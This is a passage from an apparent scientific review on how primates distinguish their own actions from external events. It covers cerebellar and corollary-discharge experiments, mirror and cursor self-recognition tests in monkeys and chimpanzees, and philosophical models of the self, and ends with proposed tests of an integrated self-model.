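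For most of the Purkinje cells, the response to a voluntary turn was close to the sum of the responses to an imposed turn and to a blocked attempt. About 40 percent of the cells reversed, firing less during voluntary turns in a direction that made them fire more during imposed ones. Zobeiri and Cullen built a model that took a weighted sum of many cells' activity. About 40 cells were enough to reproduce the weak response of the fastigial neurons, but without reversing cells the model would have needed more than 200.

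The model shows that Purkinje cells could supply the cancelling signal, but the researchers chose its weights to fit the result and did not test whether silencing the cells abolishes the cancellation. The model is also in tension with the finding that a single cell's response to a voluntary turn is roughly the sum of its responses to an imposed turn and a blocked attempt. Fastigial neurons don't respond to blocked attempts, so the weights have to make the Purkinje cells' responses to those attempts add up to zero. If every cell's responses summed exactly, the command signal would then drop out of the total, and voluntary and imposed turns would produce the same output. The cancellation must therefore depend on departures from an exact sum. The sum predicted the size of the observed responses with an R² of 0.74, which leaves room for such departures, but adding a command signal to a sensory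 signal can't be the whole mechanism.

The head-movement experiments are the clearest demonstration of a forward model in primates. They show a neural response that depends on who caused the movement, a command signal that precedes the movement, and a prediction that changes with experience. But the neurons feed balance reflexes, and the monkey needs this distinction so that those reflexes don't resist its own head turns. The experiments don't show whether a monkey could use the same signal to choose an answer for a reward.

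### A copy of the command to move the eyes

While the cerebellar recordings concern the comparison of predictions with feedback, experiments on eye movements have traced the copied command itself. Sommer and Wurtz (2002), in *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, studied a route from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that launches rapid eye movements, through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. Neurons along this route fire before an eye movement, in a pattern that depends on where the eye will go.

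The test requires a monkey to use information about its own last eye movement. Two lights flash one after the other, and the monkey must then look at both locations in darkness. If the first flash is to the right of the starting point and the second is directly above the first, the second eye movement should go straight up. A monkey with no information about its first movement would instead look up and to the right, because the second flash was in that direction from the starting point.

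Sommer and Wurtz temporarily silenced the thalamic part of the route with a drug. Single eye movements remained accurate, so the route wasn't producing them. On the two-flash task, the monkeys' second movements shifted in the predicted direction, but only by 19 percent of the shift expected from a complete loss of the copy. *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2008), a review of this work, reports a larger effect on a finer measure. Monkeys' first movements vary a little from trial to trial, and their second movements normally correct for 97 percent of that variation, but they corrected for only 39 percent with the route silenced. Both effects appeared only when the first movement went towards the side of space that the silenced neurons represent.

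The partial loss means either that the drug missed some of the neurons or that the brain has other routes for the copy. Sensation from the eye muscles is unlikely to replace the copy. In experiments the review describes, researchers used electrical stimulation to displace a monkey's eye while the monkey was preparing to look at a target. When they stimulated the nerve cells that drive the eye muscles, the monkey did not correct for the displacement, although its muscles had moved. When they stimulated the superior colliculus, where a copy could arise, the monkey corrected fully, even after surgeons had cut the nerves that carry sensation from the eye muscles. For eye movements, then, the brain relies on the command and hardly uses the felt movement. The trackball experiments could not separate the two.

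The copy of the eye-movement command also changes vision directly. Around the time of an eye movement, some frontal neurons begin to respond to the part of the scene that will be in their field of view afterwards. Silencing the thalamic route that carries the copy halved this shift. The copy helps the monkey keep track of where things are, but these experiments did not require the monkey to judge whether it had moved its eyes or something else had moved the scene.

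### Hearing one's own altered call

Marmosets are small, very vocal monkeys. When one calls, many neurons in its auditory cortex fire less than usual, but most of those neurons fire more when it hears recorded calls. In *Neural substrates of vocalization feedback monitoring in primate auditory cortex*, Eliades and Wang (2008) altered the sound of marmosets' voices as they called. According to *Limited Pre-Speech Auditory Modulation in Individuals Who Stutter*, which discusses the result, many of the suppressed neurons became strongly excited when the monkey heard its voice shifted by two semitones, a frequency change of about 12 percent. As a group, the suppressed neurons were more sensitive to the change than neurons excited by calling.

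Eliades and Tsunada (2018), in *Auditory cortical activity drives feedback-dependent vocal control in marmosets*, asked whether the monkeys use this signal. Shifting the voice up or down made two marmosets change their pitch in the opposite direction. The correction began after about 215 milliseconds and was only about 4 to 10 percent of the shift. The suppressed neurons fired more from about 100 milliseconds after the shift began. Making the voice louder without changing its pitch did not have this effect, which suggests that the neurons were not just responding to a stronger sound.

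The evidence linking the neurons to the correction is weaker. Activity in the first 200 milliseconds was significantly related to the size of the later correction in 8.8 percent of the recorded units, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Electrically stimulating the auditory cortex gives firmer evidence, because it changed the pitch of calls, typically within 40 milliseconds. This shows that the area can influence the voice, but not that the monkeys' natural corrections depend on the comparison.

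*Vocal Error Monitoring in the Primate Auditory Cortex* (Eliades and Tsunada, 2025) concludes that the auditory cortex encodes the degree of error through both the activity of individual units and changes in which neurons take part. This is closer to the comparator formula than the responses of fastigial neurons, which reflected the movement more than the size of the error.

### The monkey's own actions and someone else's

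Other experiments compare the activity of neurons when a monkey acts and when it watches another agent act. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* (Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues, 2021) reviews them. In one experiment, two monkeys took turns pressing a coloured button, and the watcher had to follow its partner's choices to know what to press later. Some neurons in the medial frontal cortex fired mainly for the partner's actions and others mainly for the monkey's own. In a later version, most of the partner neurons fired less when a film of a monkey replaced the live partner, and less still for a filmed object.

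The results with a cursor are different. In one experiment, a monkey moved a cursor to a target whose colour matched a cue, and on other trials it watched the computer do so. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan reaching. Of the neurons that favoured a direction before the monkey moved, 84 percent favoured the same direction when it only watched. Ferrucci and colleagues conclude that the few recordings made while monkeys watched a cursor showed no neurons specific to the other agent's actions.

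However, the experiment could hardly have found neurons that responded only to the computer's movements, because the experimenters tested neurons during watching only if those neurons had already shown a preferred direction when the monkey acted. The monkey also did not need to track who was in control. When monkeys took turns with a human and had to remember the human's choice, recordings in the same premotor area found mostly separate groups of neurons for the two agents. The difference could come from the living partner, the need to pay attention, or the choice of neurons, and no single experiment has yet separated these factors by varying them one at a time.

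A monkey could recognise its own cursor even without neurons that represent the computer's movements, because a comparator does not need to represent the other agent.

### Whose arm is it?

Other neurons help to identify a seen arm as the monkey's own. Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical inference of body representation in the macaque brain*, hid a monkey's arm and showed it a video arm, sometimes rotated away from the real one. The monkey then reached for a target. When the two arms were close together, the video arm pulled the monkey's reaches off course, as though the monkey were treating it as its own. When they were far apart, the monkey relied more on where it felt its arm to be.

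This is what we would expect if the brain estimates whether sight and touch have a common source. A small gap between them could easily come from errors in seeing and feeling one arm, but a large gap probably means they have separate sources. Activity in the premotor cortex followed this estimate as the gap changed.

The estimate concerns body ownership rather than agency, because it compares two sensations of position and would also work if an experimenter held the monkey's arm still or moved it. Ownership and agency are easy to confuse in a reaching task because the monkey moves voluntarily while it judges whether the arm is its own. Passive movement would separate them here too. The video arm should still seem to be the monkey's own, but the response to unexpected movement should return.

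### One comparator or many?

The recordings seem to fit several comparators better than one, because neurons in different brain areas do different calculations. The frontal neurons shift which part of the visual field they respond to, the fastigial neurons strengthen or weaken their response to motion, and the auditory neurons respond according to the size of an error.

The brain separates self-caused signals from outside ones more specifically than one comparator for each sense would allow. While the monkeys learned to turn their heads against resistance, the neighbouring fastigial neurons that respond to the body did not change. The brain also cancels self-caused head motion in some pathways but not others. Zobeiri and Cullen point out that during voluntary turns, reflexes that steady the eyes still receive the full signal, while pathways for posture receive a much weaker one. A single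 "self-caused" label attached to a movement and sent throughout the brain would not produce this pattern.

The comparators could still share parts. The cerebellum makes predictions for many kinds of movement, and some signals from different motor areas meet. In the preprint *Ascending and descending motor pathways converge in the centrolateral nucleus*, Naeem, Masterson and colleagues (2026) found single thalamic neurons in mice that receive movement signals from both the midbrain and the motor cortex. These cells might compare the timing of the two signals, but the researchers studied connections in mice, not how monkeys judge what they caused.

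A direct test of whether the comparators are separate would disturb one and check the others. If they are separate, unexpected resistance to a monkey's head turns should not affect how well it then corrects an altered call, whereas a shared system might make the correction worse. Researchers could also look for common parts by silencing the thalamic route for eye movements during a cursor task.

Nobody appears to have published recordings of neurons from a monkey choosing which of two cursors it controls. The nearest experiments show one cursor at a time and never require the monkey to report whether it is in control. The link between hand and cursor is also arbitrary, unlike the brain's control of the head, so the monkey has to learn from scratch how its hand will move the cursor. An experimenter could record from the cerebellum and premotor cortex while a monkey steers one cursor beside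 a replayed one and chooses which it controls, then delay the monkey's cursor for a few hundred trials. If the brain uses the same mechanism as for head movements, some neurons should respond more to the monkey's own cursor when the delay begins and less with practice, and the monkey's choices should become less accurate and recover at the same pace.

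## Does recognising a cursor go with recognising oneself in a mirror?

The two abilities do not always go together. Rhesus monkeys can learn to pick out the cursor they control, but without special training they treat their reflection as another monkey or ignore it. Some chimpanzees can do both, but nobody appears to have checked whether those that do well with cursors are the ones that recognise themselves in mirrors.

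### The mark test

*Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015) describes the standard test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He gave chimpanzees and macaques ten days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put an odourless dye on the forehead and one ear. When the animals woke, neither species touched the marks before he brought the mirror back. The chimpanzees then used the reflection to guide their fingers to the marks, and often sniffed their fingers afterwards, but the macaques did not. The chimpanzees had already begun using the mirror to look inside their mouths, which no macaque did.

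Reported pass rates for chimpanzees on the mirror test range from 20 to 80 percent, according to *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* (Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa, 2017). Age also makes a difference. In a study of 92 captive chimpanzees, only one of the 46 aged two to six recognised itself.

The rhesus monkeys' mixed results on the cursor and mirror tests have three possible explanations. Tracking one's own actions and recognising one's own body may be separate abilities. The mirror test may require something extra, such as matching a whole reflected body to one's own, caring about a spot of dye, or tolerating eye contact with the reflection. Or monkeys may be able to pass the cursor tests without a sense of self, in which case passing is not evidence of one. More than one of these explanations could be true.

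### Do the same animals pass both?

If the two abilities are separate, some individuals should have one without the other. *A note on the responses of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) to live self-images* (Hirata, 2007) gives some indirect evidence, because its ten adult chimpanzees lived at the institute where Kaneko and Tomonaga ran the cursor tests. Only three of the seven females had a record of clear self-recognition. Chloe and Puchi explored their own bodies during the study, and Ai had passed a mark test at age eight.

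The cursor studies also used three adult females, and all three did very well. If they came from Hirata's seven and were chosen without regard to mirror self-recognition, the chance that they were the three with a record of it is 1 in 35. So at least one chimpanzee probably recognised her cursor without ever having clearly recognised her reflection. This is limited evidence that the two abilities are separate, because a chimpanzee may simply lose interest in her reflection. Ai largely ignored mirrors and monitors when Hirata tested her at 22.

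Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, tested the same apes on two tasks, neither of which used a cursor. They gave 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas small handheld mirrors, and later a problem in which the ape's own weight blocked what it was trying to do. Only some chimpanzees showed signs of recognising themselves, while the two species did equally well on the weight problem. An animal's performance on one task did not predict its performance on the other.

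This result fits the idea that the two abilities are separate. But with 15 animals, only a correlation above about 0.5 would reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

### What a mirror demands

Interest in marks is the easiest of the mirror test's extra demands to check. Some researchers put a second mark on the wrist, where the animal can see it without the mirror. An animal that inspects its wrist but not its forehead is interested in marks and has failed for some other reason. Two of the five chimpanzees that Hirata and colleagues tested behaved this way, removing stickers from their arms and legs but never from their faces. Other researchers used chocolate paste to make the mark more attractive to marmosets. The marmosets did not find it on their own heads, and some tried to lick it off the mirror.

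Anderson and Gallup list angled mirrors among the many aids that have failed to produce convincing self-recognition in monkeys. Angling the mirror prevents eye contact, which might otherwise stop a monkey from looking at its reflection for long enough to learn from it, since a staring face is a threat to many primates. Long exposure has not worked either. Gallup told Scientific American, in *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections*, that he kept two macaques with a mirror for 15 years. They understood something about mirrors, since they would turn to confront a person whose reflection they saw, but they never recognised themselves.

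The best evidence against the staring-face explanation comes from an experiment that Menzel, Savage-Rumbaugh and Lawson published in 1985. The animal had to reach for hidden food on the far side of a barrier while watching its own hand in a mirror. Chimpanzees did this easily. Rhesus monkeys failed, and they threatened the reflected hand as it approached the food. The task did not require them to look at a face, and the reflected hand moved whenever their own did.

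A comparator should have had plenty of movement to compare here, but a mirror reverses some of it. The reflected hand moves left or up with the real hand, but when the real hand moves towards the mirror, the reflection moves the opposite way. In the earlier formula, sideways and vertical steps give an error of 0, while steps in depth give 4, the same as the opposite cursor. If a third of the reaching is in depth, the error averages 1.33 per step before noise, compared with 2 for an unrelated hand. An untrained monkey might well take the reflection for somebody else's hand.

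A monkey could learn to predict its reflection's movements better, as the cursor monkeys learned what a joystick does. Much of the puzzle about rhesus monkeys comes from comparing a cursor test given after long training with a mirror test usually given without any.

### Teaching monkeys to use a mirror

In *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015), Chang, Fang and colleagues sat monkeys in front of a mirror and shone an irritating laser on their faces, so that each monkey could feel the spot it saw in the mirror. Touching the spot earned food. After two to five weeks of this training, the monkeys touched a light they couldn't feel, a spot of odourless dye, and a virtual mark added to a video image of their face.

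Back in their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks and then looked at or smelled their fingers, and used the mirror to examine body parts they couldn't normally see. Four control monkeys that were used to the mirror but hadn't been trained did neither. Toda and Platt (2015), in *Animal Cognition*, welcomed the result as closing a gap between monkeys and apes.

Anderson and Gallup call the monkeys' behaviour a trained simulation of self-recognition and compare the training to coaching someone in the answers to an intelligence test. The monkeys had long experience of marks on their faces, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had no way of knowing that anyone had marked them. The dye in the videos also looked fresh enough to see or feel without a mirror. Anderson and Gallup add that the monkeys touched laser spots on the wall as readily as spots on their own bodies, and that their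 supposed self-exploration consisted of simple acts such as pulling at their hair.

de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, is just as dismissive of responses shaped by thousands of rewards. But he thinks that pairing sight with touch does help monkeys connect a reflection with their own bodies, and he calls what they can pass a "Felt Mark Test". Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, had seen something similar without any training. Monkeys with surgical implants in their heads, which they could presumably feel, turned to a mirror to groom the skin around them. One held the mirror at the right angle with its other hand.

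The objection about wall spots is that a monkey that touches every spot may have learned only that touching spots earns a reward, but this explains why it reaches, not how it finds the right place. A harder question is whether the laser's heat taught each monkey to memorise which places on its face go with which places in the mirror.

In a second study, *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, Chang and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by keeping the face out of the training. The monkeys sat with their heads held still and learned to touch a harmless laser spot on a board beside them that they could see only in the mirror. In a commentary, Liu, Liu and Huang (2017) report that training took two to four weeks and that the final success rate was up to 100 percent. Chang's team then moved the spot to the monkeys' faces. All three trained monkeys touched it there and later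 passed the dye test, both in the chair and in their home cages.

Liu and colleagues also checked what the trained monkeys thought they were looking at. They separated a trained and an untrained monkey with a wall that was sometimes glass and sometimes a mirror. Both monkeys behaved socially when the wall was glass, but only the trained one responded to the mirror by touching itself.

The move from board to face rules out a memorised list of facial spots, but the monkeys may have learned a more general rule, to reach for the point in space that matches the point in the mirror. This rule would also work for spots on the face while the monkey's head was fixed, because the face was then just another place where a spot could land. The home-cage results are harder to explain this way, because the monkeys were moving freely and nobody had rewarded them for inspecting their own genitals.

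Even so, the capuchin researcher Annika Paukner told Popular Science, in *The test used to see if animals are self-aware might not actually*, that perhaps the monkeys' understanding of mirrors had changed and not their sense of themselves. That is probably the best reading. If so, rhesus monkeys' usual failure on the mirror test is weak evidence about whether they have a self, since a few weeks of practice with a board removed it.

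Three animals from the laboratory that devised the training are weak evidence for this conclusion. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* adds a Japanese macaque from a different laboratory. The experimenter touched her and moved her limbs in front of a full-length mirror, and never rewarded her for touching herself. She later touched laser spots on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror.

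The experimenter made the movements during the monkey's training, so she could learn how a seen limb goes with a felt one without issuing any motor command. That kind of learning has more to do with body ownership than with agency. If it is enough for mirrors, the first explanation gains some support, because a cursor has no felt position to match. But she was presumably free to move by herself at other times, and evidence from one monkey can't settle the question.

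### Live video

Researchers can use live television to test self-recognition separately from knowledge of mirrors, because they can change the picture's angle, size and timing. In an experiment by Menzel, Savage-Rumbaugh and Lawson, chimpanzees found a hidden target by watching their own hand on live closed-circuit television and steering its image to the target like a cursor.

Hirata's 2007 study used two monitors. One showed the chimpanzee's face at about life size, with left and right reversed compared with a mirror. The other showed her whole body from behind at a fifth of life size. Over three sessions, Chloe explored herself 14 times and Puchi 12 times, and each touched only body parts visible on the monitor she was watching. They began after looking for about a minute in total.

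The rear view is more revealing because few chimpanzees can have seen their own backs from that angle. Puchi, who started by feeling the back of her head, is therefore very unlikely to have relied on remembering what she looked like. The most likely cue is that the figure moved when she did. If so, recognising oneself in a mirror and recognising a cursor have at least this cue in common in some chimpanzees.

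Recognising a cursor and recognising oneself in a mirror may share a component without being the same ability. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* reports that capuchins clearly distinguish live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, but show no explicit signs of recognising themselves. In *Sense of Self in Baby Chimpanzees*, Itakura, Izumi and colleagues found that three infants turned their mouths towards an experimenter's touch on the cheek more than towards the touch of their own hand. The experimenter moved the infants' hands, so the result concerns telling one's own body from other things, not agency. Chimpanzees usually don't recognise themselves in mirrors until they are at least two, so the result also shows that a simple distinction between self and outside can appear earlier than mirror recognition.

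Hirata and colleagues cite Kaneko and Tomonaga's 2011 cursor result and remark that telling such images apart does not necessarily imply self-recognition. De Waal, by contrast, lists picking out a self-controlled cursor among the tests that should supplement the mirror. He thinks every animal needs some concept of itself, if only to judge whether a branch will hold its weight. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an animal must know before the word "self" applies.

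### When the picture lags

A comparator checks a prediction against what is happening now, so a delay can disrupt the match. A lag much shorter than the movement has little effect, but once the lag is as long as the movement, the picture fits no better than an unrelated recording. If a chimpanzee raises her hand for half a second and the screen runs a second late, the picture shows the movement only after she has stopped. A simple comparator would find no match, and lengthening the delay to four seconds would make no difference.

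Hirata and colleagues tested five chimpanzees with delays of this kind. An experimenter openly put ten small stickers on the chimpanzee's face and head, watched her for two minutes with the monitor off, and then showed one of eight videos for two minutes. Four videos showed the chimpanzee live or delayed by one, two or four seconds. The four controls were recordings of the same chimpanzee made more than a week earlier and films of a familiar person, each with and without stickers. Each animal saw every video five times.

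Three of the five chimpanzees (Loi, Tsubaki and Mizuki) consistently removed stickers while watching the live and delayed pictures, but did so much less often during the controls. They didn't need to learn this during the experiment. Loi removed at least one sticker the first time he saw a delayed picture, with a four-second delay, and the other two did the same with a two-second delay. These three were also the ones that had removed every sticker in front of an ordinary mirror.

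In an earlier study, three-year-old children passed when the video was delayed by one second but not by two. One boy, watching himself two seconds late, said that the child on the screen was his friend. Some psychologists think that passing with a delay requires a sense of oneself as lasting through time. This idea comes from Daniel Povinelli, and *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions* describes it as a distinction between a present self and a "proper" self that connects past actions with current ones. Hirata and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have something like the "proper" self.

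A comparator with a short memory could do the same job. It would store the predictions p from the last few seconds and look for the delay d that makes them fit the picture s best:

E(d) = Σ |p(t − d) − s(t)|²

If the smallest error is close to zero, the picture shows what the animal was doing d seconds ago. This requires remembering one's own movements for four seconds, but not having an idea of one's life over years. The children's trouble with a two-second delay would then reflect a shorter memory or a search over a narrower range of delays.

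The chimpanzees could also have succeeded without matching movements. They knew about the stickers, so seeing a stickered face might have reminded them to pull theirs off. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because old recordings with stickers prompted much less removal. But the researchers had cut all self-touching from those recordings to avoid accidental matches, while the delayed picture still included it. A chimpanzee that scratched her cheek would see a chimpanzee scratch its cheek two seconds later, and might copy it. Showing an old recording with the touching left in would test this.

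Marking the animals openly is a smaller problem. Hirata and colleagues argue that hiding a sticker on the same animal dozens of times would be nearly impossible, and that telling human infants about a mark does not help them pass the mirror test.

It seems odd that the chimpanzees tolerated a four-second delay in the video when slight delays in the cursor work hurt the best performer. She could use only the movement of two dots, and the wrong dot moved the way her own usually did. A delayed video also shows the room, the animal's posture and an experimenter's hand delivering food about every 20 seconds, any of which could reveal that the scene is recent. Researchers could remove these cues by reducing the video to a few dots marking the chimpanzee's joints, and rewarding each chimpanzee for choosing her movements from two seconds earlier over an old recording. If Loi, Tsubaki and Mizuki still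 chose correctly, they would be matching movements across a delay, and the same three animals could then try a cursor that lagged by two seconds.

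## Do these abilities add up to one model of the self?

Picking out a cursor, reporting a past action and using a mirror could be separate skills, or they could all draw on one self-model. Such a model would be a single representation of oneself that joins action, body, place, time and memory and guides many kinds of decision. Most of the primate studies tested one ability at a time, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. The main exception is Hoffman's memory experiment, which found almost no connection between what a monkey remembered about its own role in an event and what it remembered about the rest of the event.

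### Self-awareness without a life story

Couchman regards picking out one's own cursor as a basic form of self-awareness. The Conversation's *Monkeys know their actions have effects* quotes him describing an "implicit sense that it is 'me'" who is moving or thinking. Kaneko and Tomonaga write that in humans, the perception of self-agency "allows us to establish the concept of self".

The reasoning is that an animal can't treat itself as one thing among others unless it can tell what it does from what merely happens. A monkey that makes this distinction separates itself from the rest of the world, even if it has no language, can't recognize itself in a mirror and can't remember last year.

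In *Philosophical Conceptions of the Self*, Shaun Gallagher (2000) distinguishes the minimal self from the narrative self. The minimal self is a person's consciousness of herself as the immediate subject of experience, with no extension in time. The narrative self has a past and a future, and exists in the stories that she and others tell about her. Gallagher counts the sense of agency as part of the minimal self, a classification that suits experiments lasting a few seconds.

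In *Narrators and Comparators* (2007), Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that the ordinary experience of acting comes from comparators in the system that controls movement. Some theorists hold instead that people know what they are doing by fitting their behaviour into a story about themselves, in which case most animals would lack this knowledge. Bayne and Pacherie accept that such stories influence what people judge about their actions. If their account is right, a monkey's lack of a life story is no reason to deny that it experiences itself as acting.

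*Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* goes further and places the ability to tell one's own actions from those of others at the core of the self. In its first experiment, people used a joystick to make a "wolf" chase a "sheep" while similar computer-controlled wolves competed with them. The researchers treated control over the wolf's movement and control over the chase's outcome as separate variables. They expected the sense of self to depend on how much control a person has at each level, so a monkey that controls a cursor could have a small degree of that sense.

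Couchman concedes in Pacific Standard that there is no evidence that monkeys understand other minds, and that nobody knows how they think about their own self-awareness or what it feels like to them.

### A match with nobody in it

A sceptic can accept all the results of the cursor studies and still reject this conclusion. Many cars have a stability system that compares the angle of the steering wheel with how the car is actually turning, and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. The system distinguishes turns the driver commanded from skids without representing the car as an object with a history or an owner.

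The comparator formula for the cursors also has no term for the animal, only for a predicted step and a seen step. A monkey could learn in the same way to choose whichever dot moves in time with a metronome, but this would not be evidence that it recognised itself. In the cursor test, one of the two signals comes from the monkey's own motor system, but the monkey can compare them without representing where either comes from.

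The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Gallagher's minimal self does not require an animal to represent itself as an object, so a comparator might be enough to produce it. But he means a kind of consciousness, and signals can match without consciousness. The neurons that stop a monkey's balance reflexes from resisting its own head turns detect such a match, but that alone is no reason to think the monkey experiences it.

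Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen (2008) argue in *Beyond the Comparator Model* that the comparator is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sense of agency, even in people. On their account, the judgement of agency requires concepts but the feeling of agency does not. A monkey's choice of an icon looks like a judgement because it is a deliberate answer to a question. But thousands of rewarded trials could also have taught the monkey to pick whichever icon had moved as expected, in which case the feeling alone could explain the choice.

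Thomas Metzinger sets a much higher standard in *Being No One* (2003). He proposes that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, and that a person experiences being a self because she can't recognise this model as a model. On his account, information about body, action and thought must form one structure, which she can use to direct her attention and behaviour. A comparator could feed information into such a structure, but it could also work without one.

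Blanke and Metzinger (2009) later argued that the simplest self-consciousness does not require agency, only identification with a whole body that has a location and a point of view. Someone lying still in a dark room meets these conditions. On this view, a cursor test measures neither the simplest form of self-consciousness nor its full structure, so its results are poor evidence for or against an animal having a self.

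### Did climbing favour a self-concept?

In *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* (1995), Daniel Povinelli and John Cant give a reason to expect apes and monkeys to differ. They argue that a self-concept evolved in the common ancestor of the great apes and humans because of how that ancestor climbed. A small monkey can run along branches with a few routine movements because its weight hardly bends them. A heavy ape bends the branches it holds and risks a fatal fall, so it has to work out in advance how its body will affect them. Povinelli and Cant think this favoured an ability to represent one's own body as a cause.

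The rhesus monkeys' success with cursors is compatible with this proposal, because a cursor has no weight and can't fall, but it suggests that the cursor test measures something other than the concept that climbing is supposed to have favoured. Chimpanzees and gorillas could both solve the weight problem that Vanhooland and colleagues gave them, which fits the proposal better. However, Khvatov cites evidence that elephants also know when their bodies are in the way, and elephants don't climb trees. Large animals may need this knowledge whether or not they climb.

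If the ancestral ape evolved a single concept covering its weight and its actions, chimpanzees that are good at weight tasks might also be good at cursor tasks. Nobody appears to have given both kinds of task to the same apes.

### Agency as one module among five

Khvatov rejects the assumption that animals have or lack one general capacity for self-awareness. His modal-modular model, published in June 2026, describes each form of self-representation by the sense that supplies the information, the property of the body or action that it concerns, and the situation in which the animal uses it. Some combinations recur often enough for him to call them modules. He proposes five:

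- body size, used to judge whether the animal can fit through a gap
- body weight, used to judge whether a support will hold or whether the body is in the way
- agency, used to judge whether the animal's own action produced or controls an event
- visible appearance, which the mirror test measures
- the animal's own signals, such as its smell or voice

Khvatov expects the modules to combine in many tasks and to differ between species. He doesn't mean that they are sealed off from each other or fixed in one part of the brain. He also separates three levels of self-representation. At the lowest level, an animal takes its body into account while moving, as when it adjusts its posture. At the middle level, it relates its own body or action to a possible outcome before committing itself. He lists agency-control tasks among the typical expressions of this level. At the highest level, an animal can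 describe and evaluate itself, which he considers fully developed only in humans.

Khvatov considers the evidence for size and weight stronger than the evidence for agency. An experimenter can measure a gap and a body and check whether the animal's choices depend on the relation between them. Success at an agency task has more alternative explanations, such as novelty, a habit of repeating the same movement, and chance coincidence between action and effect. By his standards for strong evidence, the Kyoto chimpanzee work falls between suggestive and strong, because the experimenters disconnected and distorted the controls but did not test transfer. Couchman's monkey work is closer to suggestive.

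Khvatov calls the independence of his modules a working hypothesis and warns that researchers might divide the self into too many pieces. He says the model would be in doubt if scores on all five kinds of task rose and fell together, if tasks meant to measure the same module gave conflicting results, or if the expected differences between modules did not replicate.

Checking whether the scores rise and fall together would take far more animals than anyone has used. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two tasks requires about 85 animals, and the cursor studies had three and six. The result would also be hard to interpret. Scores could rise together without a shared self-model if some animals are more attentive or more motivated by raisins. They could also vary separately in animals that do have a shared self-model, if the differences came from eyesight or joystick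 skill. Testing how information moves between abilities within a single animal would be more direct.

### Five tests of integration

Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to recognise the cursor she steers with her right hand. An experimenter could then let her steer with her foot, or replace the cursor with a tone whose pitch follows her hand. If she has only learned to match the cursor's movements to those of her right hand, she should need about as much training as a chimpanzee new to the task. If she has learned to look for whatever she is controlling, she should do better than the newcomer from the first trials. The comparison with a newcomer is essential because a comparator can also learn new links between movements and their effects.

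The animal should also be able to indicate later, from memory, which of several events it caused. A single stored mark for "match" would not be enough for this.

If a chimpanzee has one model of the self, information about agency should affect decisions she wasn't trained to base on it. For example, if a bowl of grapes tips over while she is rolling a trackball, whether she should roll it again depends on whether she tipped the bowl. An animal that uses its sense of agency only to earn raisins in a cursor test would gain nothing from it here.

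An integrated model of the self would also link agency to the body, place and time of the event. Animals should then be more likely to remember what moved, where it went and how long ago when they remember "I moved it", and this association should be stronger than differences in attention would explain.

The most revealing test would be to make a chimpanzee mistake the distractor for her own cursor, then check whether she also misremembers which target she hit and starts her next movement from the wrong place. If she chose the wrong cursor on 30 percent of trials and the wrong target on 30 percent, both mistakes would occur together on about 9 percent of trials if they were independent, but could do so on as many as 30 percent if they came from a single mistaken model.

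The table shows whether the main primate studies meet each test. "Partly" means that a study found some supporting evidence but did not rule out a simpler explanation, or that it examined only part of what the test requires.

| Study | New limb or display | Memory | Unrelated decisions | Body, place and time | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Tomonaga's 2011 cursor test, chimpanzees | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
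| Kaneko and Tomonaga's 2012 and 2014 studies, chimpanzees | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Fails, weakly |
| Couchman's 2012 and 2015 cursor tests, monkeys | Not addressed | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys* | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
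| Hoffman's memory test, monkeys | Not addressed | Partly | Not addressed | Fails | Not addressed |
| Hirata and colleagues' delayed video, chimpanzees | Partly | Partly | Not addressed | Partly | Not addressed |
| Chang and colleagues' mirror training, monkeys | Partly | Not addressed | Partly | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Fang and colleagues' video arm, monkeys | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly | Partly |
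| Sommer and Wurtz's eye movements, monkeys | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly |

Kaneko and Tomonaga's experiments with delayed and tilted cursors come close to the transfer test and the error test, but the researchers measured only which cursor the chimpanzee chose. Kaneko told Live Science that several factors that people pay little attention to might disrupt a chimpanzee's sense of agency, so small distortions could be enough to fool the animal.

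The second row shows a weak failure because the chimpanzees used the cursor's path to steer but hardly used it to choose. An error in one process apparently doesn't affect the other, though this comparison draws on separate experiments.

Hoffman's monkeys get only "partly" for memory in the table because each trial contained a single event. Their binding result is the clearest failure in the table, but most of them barely remembered their own role when they couldn't predict the question, so they had little to bind the other memories to.

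Hirata's chimpanzees used both a mirror and a monitor, and three of them connected a picture of themselves with what they had done up to four seconds earlier. The mirror-trained monkeys went on to inspect themselves in mirrors without being rewarded, which is the closest any of these studies comes to showing an ability carry over to an unrelated decision. But they may have brought an understanding of mirrors, rather than of themselves, back to their home cages. In Fang's experiment, when a monkey misjudged where its arm was, the error also affected its next reach. In Sommer and Wurtz's work, blocking the copied command affected both the next eye movement and the way frontal neurons tracked the scene. In these last two cases, one signal has more than one use, but all the uses involve seeing and moving.

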